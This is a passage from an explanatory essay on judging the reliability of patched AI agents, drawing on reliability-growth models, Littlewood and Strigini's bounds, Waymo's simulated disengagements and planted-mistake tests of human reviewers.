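A second type of model treats each cause of failure separately and multiplies its failure rate by one minus a "fix effectiveness factor", the share of those failures that the fix prevents. Analysts estimate the factor from expert judgment or past projects. It is usually below 1 because corrective action rarely eliminates a cause entirely, according to ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*.

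Suppose that 12 of the refund agent's 20 wrong payments came from shared surnames, five from gift cards, and three from causes that each appeared once. The developer has patched all of them, but hasn't run a new test. The estimated failure rate depends on how an analyst treats the old failures:

| Treatment of the 20 failures | Estimated rate of wrong payments |
|---|---|
| Remove every failure with a patched cause | 0% |
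| Assume that each patch prevents 70% of such failures | 0.6% |
| Do the same and add 0.3% for causes not yet seen | 0.9% |
| Keep all 20 | 2.0% |

Removing fixed failures from the record can overstate an agent's reliability, even though the agent that made those mistakes no longer exists and counting them would penalise a developer for finding and correcting faults. In simulations of two schemes that discounted fixed failures for certain missiles, the reliability estimates were far too high, especially when the missiles' true reliability had improved only modestly. The National Research Council also warns that projections are too optimistic if they ignore causes of failure that testing hasn't revealed.

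The 0.9% estimate is more defensible, but it depends on the 70% factor, and a factor of 90% would make it 0.5%. When the measured result is well short of the target, the council considers such projections weak evidence that the system has met it, and recommends further testing. Projections for agents need extra caution because a new line in an agent's instructions may affect every conversation, whereas engineers who strengthen one bracket can often be confident that the rest of the aircraft is unchanged.

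Some defence plans also leave a margin for surprises. In one example in the council's report, the developer aims for 90 hours between failures during development, expects 81 in the first realistic operational test, and must achieve 65. An agent's developer could set a stricter target for tests with simulated customers than for work with real ones.

### How much a clean record shows

The best evidence about a patched agent is a new test that begins after the last change. Even a perfect result supports only a modest claim. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for a time t₀ without failure, and the assessor began with no idea of its failure rate, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is

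t₀ / (t + t₀)

The formula follows from treating all failure rates as equally plausible at the start. When t equals t₀, the chance is 50%, so a refund agent with 300 clean conversations has an even chance of completing another 300 without a wrong payment. For a 95% chance, the claim has to be limited to about the next 16 conversations.

A developer might add that its earlier releases, patched in the same way, all turned out well. Littlewood and Strigini treat each release as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n successes in n trials, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five good releases. Even this may be too high, because it depends on the new agent resembling the old ones.

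Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend a cautious way of combining tests with other evidence in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor states only a belief that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. The method considers every detailed set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion. Before any testing, the worst-case chance of a failure on the next task is about 10%, because the assessor's remaining 10% of belief could all be in the possibility that the agent always fails. After 300 independent runs without a failure, it is about 0.11%. Most of that assurance comes from the initial 90% confidence, which the developer has to justify with evidence other than the 300 runs.

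Agent runs are seldom fully independent, however, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the conservative approach to that problem.

Fast simulation makes long tests easier, but doubts about the test setup then limit what the results can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier argument and still consider its basic message valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more doubt now fell on the test harness and the oracle. Agent tests have the same problem. A developer can run a million conversations with simulated customers, but if those customers never lie about their order numbers, a million clean results won't show how the agent handles customers who do.

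### What would have happened without the driver

The question of repair is especially important for self-driving cars, because companies test them with a person ready to take over. If that person prevents every crash, the crash record is little evidence of how safe the car would be with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, addressed this by simulating what its cars would have done without the takeover.

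Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, cover 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators, and 65,000 miles in 2019 and 2020 without them. For each takeover, or "disengagement", the analysis had up to four steps:

1. Waymo loaded the car's position, speed and sensor data into a simulator and let the same version of the driving software continue for a few seconds.
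2. The simulator checked whether the car's new path crossed the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it did, a model of human reactions estimated how that person would have braked or swerved in response.
4. If the two still touched, Waymo counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity.

The cars had 20 actual contacts, and the simulations added 27 that the operators had prevented, for a total of 47. Schwall and colleagues report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts because they count two of the actual ones, which would have been worse without the operator, as simulated. Counting only actual contacts would have missed more than half of the total. Eight of the 47 were serious enough to set off an airbag, and five of those were simulated.

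Waymo used what clinical trialists call the hypothetical strategy. It also avoided retesting a patched system on the cases used to patch it. Its engineers had used the 2019 takeovers to improve the software, and Schwall and colleagues say that rerunning those takeovers with the newest version "could be misleading".

The simulated counts are still uncertain. They depend on Waymo's own model of human reactions, which produces a single response to each situation, while a real driver might be quick, slow or looking at a phone. The simulations may therefore include crashes that a real driver would have avoided and miss others that would have happened. They also leave out any second collision after the first. No severe crashes occurred, but 6.1 million miles are too few to estimate their rate.

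Results also depend on which takeovers the analysts include. Waymo found no contact in more than 99.9% of its simulated disengagements, while a study described in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) concluded that 68% of disengagements had averted an imminent collision. Much of the gap is probably because Waymo counted every time automated driving ended, including routine cases, whereas the other study examined the events leading up to crashes.

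The California DMV has since dropped its disengagement reports, which relied on raw counts of takeovers. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction has left the system unable to drive reliably. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), in force since 28 April 2026, also cover hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled.

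Waymo can now measure much of what it once had to simulate. It publishes crash rates for trips without a human driver, which totalled about 220 million miles by March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. These miles are far better evidence than simulated takeovers, but they became available only after deployment. Before deployment, a developer has to combine methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough alone.

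An evaluator can apply Waymo's method to agents by letting a copy of the run continue whenever a supervisor steps in. This is easier than simulating traffic if the agent is editing code, but if it is talking to a customer, the evaluator again needs a model of how a person would respond.

### Recovery as part of the design

The case against first-attempt scores is that engineers build safe systems from parts that fail. A nuclear power station has an emergency shutdown system, and nobody would assess the station's safety without counting it. A first-attempt score leaves out repairs, so it can make a well-designed service look more dangerous than it is.

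Suppose one shop uses an agent that pays the wrong person in 10% of conversations, but holds every payment for a day while staff compare it with the order. Staff notice 95% of the mistakes and correct 99% of those, but 1% of the corrections come too late. The residual harm rate is about 0.7%. Another shop uses an agent that makes this mistake in only 3% of conversations, but it sends the money at once and can't recover it, so its harm rate is also 3%. A buyer who compared only first-attempt scores would choose the second service, which does about four times as much harm.

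Tests also suggest that agents recover well from some faults. Rabanser and colleagues gave tools a 20% chance of failing, with faults such as rejected logins and broken calls, and most models did almost as well as before. In Gupta's tests, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 injected faults, while one that stopped to reflect on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. These recoveries happened within an attempt, so a first-attempt score already includes them. It leaves out safeguards outside the agent, such as a payment hold or a human reviewer. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review with making coding assistants widely useful despite their imperfect reliability.

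This is a strong argument for assessing the whole service, but it doesn't justify assuming that the outer layers work. Engineers set a separate limit on the probability that a plant's shutdown system fails when needed. Littlewood and Strigini give a figure of one in 10 million for the protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B. A developer who relies on reviewers to make an agent safe should likewise state how often the reviewers may miss a mistake, and test whether they meet that standard.

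People may also perform better in a test than they will later. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, restricted their use of phones and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues warn that the operators' performance doesn't predict how other drivers would do. A shop assistant who approves hundreds of refunds a day, nearly all of them correct, has none of that support.

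### Evidence that would justify counting repairs

To count repairs in a safety case, a developer needs evidence for each term in the formula:

- Mistakes (f): first-attempt results on new tasks, from after the last change to the agent, with the severity of each mistake.
- Detection (d): results from planting known mistakes in ordinary work without telling the reviewers or checking program which cases they are. An independent audit of accepted work should look for mistakes that nobody planted.
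- Repair (r): independent grading of the corrected work, including a check for new damage, with the staff, tools and working hours that the deployed service will have.
- Timing (h): records of when each mistake took effect, when somebody noticed it and when the repair was complete, compared with how quickly the harm would occur.

Planting mistakes lets a shop measure its detection rate, which it can't do from its own records. If staff caught 70 wrong payments last month, there may have been 70 in total or 700. The planted mistakes should resemble the agent's real ones, since obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are.

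The number of planted mistakes needed depends on the claim. If an agent makes mistakes in 10% of conversations, keeping the harm rate below 1% means preventing harm from at least 90% of those mistakes. If detection, repair and timing are equally reliable, each has to succeed about 97% of the time. Showing this for detection alone takes about 100 planted mistakes with no misses, by the zero-event bound. To keep the harm rate below one in 1,000, each would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time, and showing that would take about 900 trials without a failure for each. Gupta's sample of 47 would be far too small, since its 38 recoveries are compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere from about 67% to 90%.

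A trial of the complete service can then test whether the terms combine as the formula predicts. The shop could start with low refund limits and a payment hold, audit a random sample of all conversations, and compare the harm it finds with the forecast. If the rate of harm is higher than forecast, the developer should find out which term was wrong before raising the limits.
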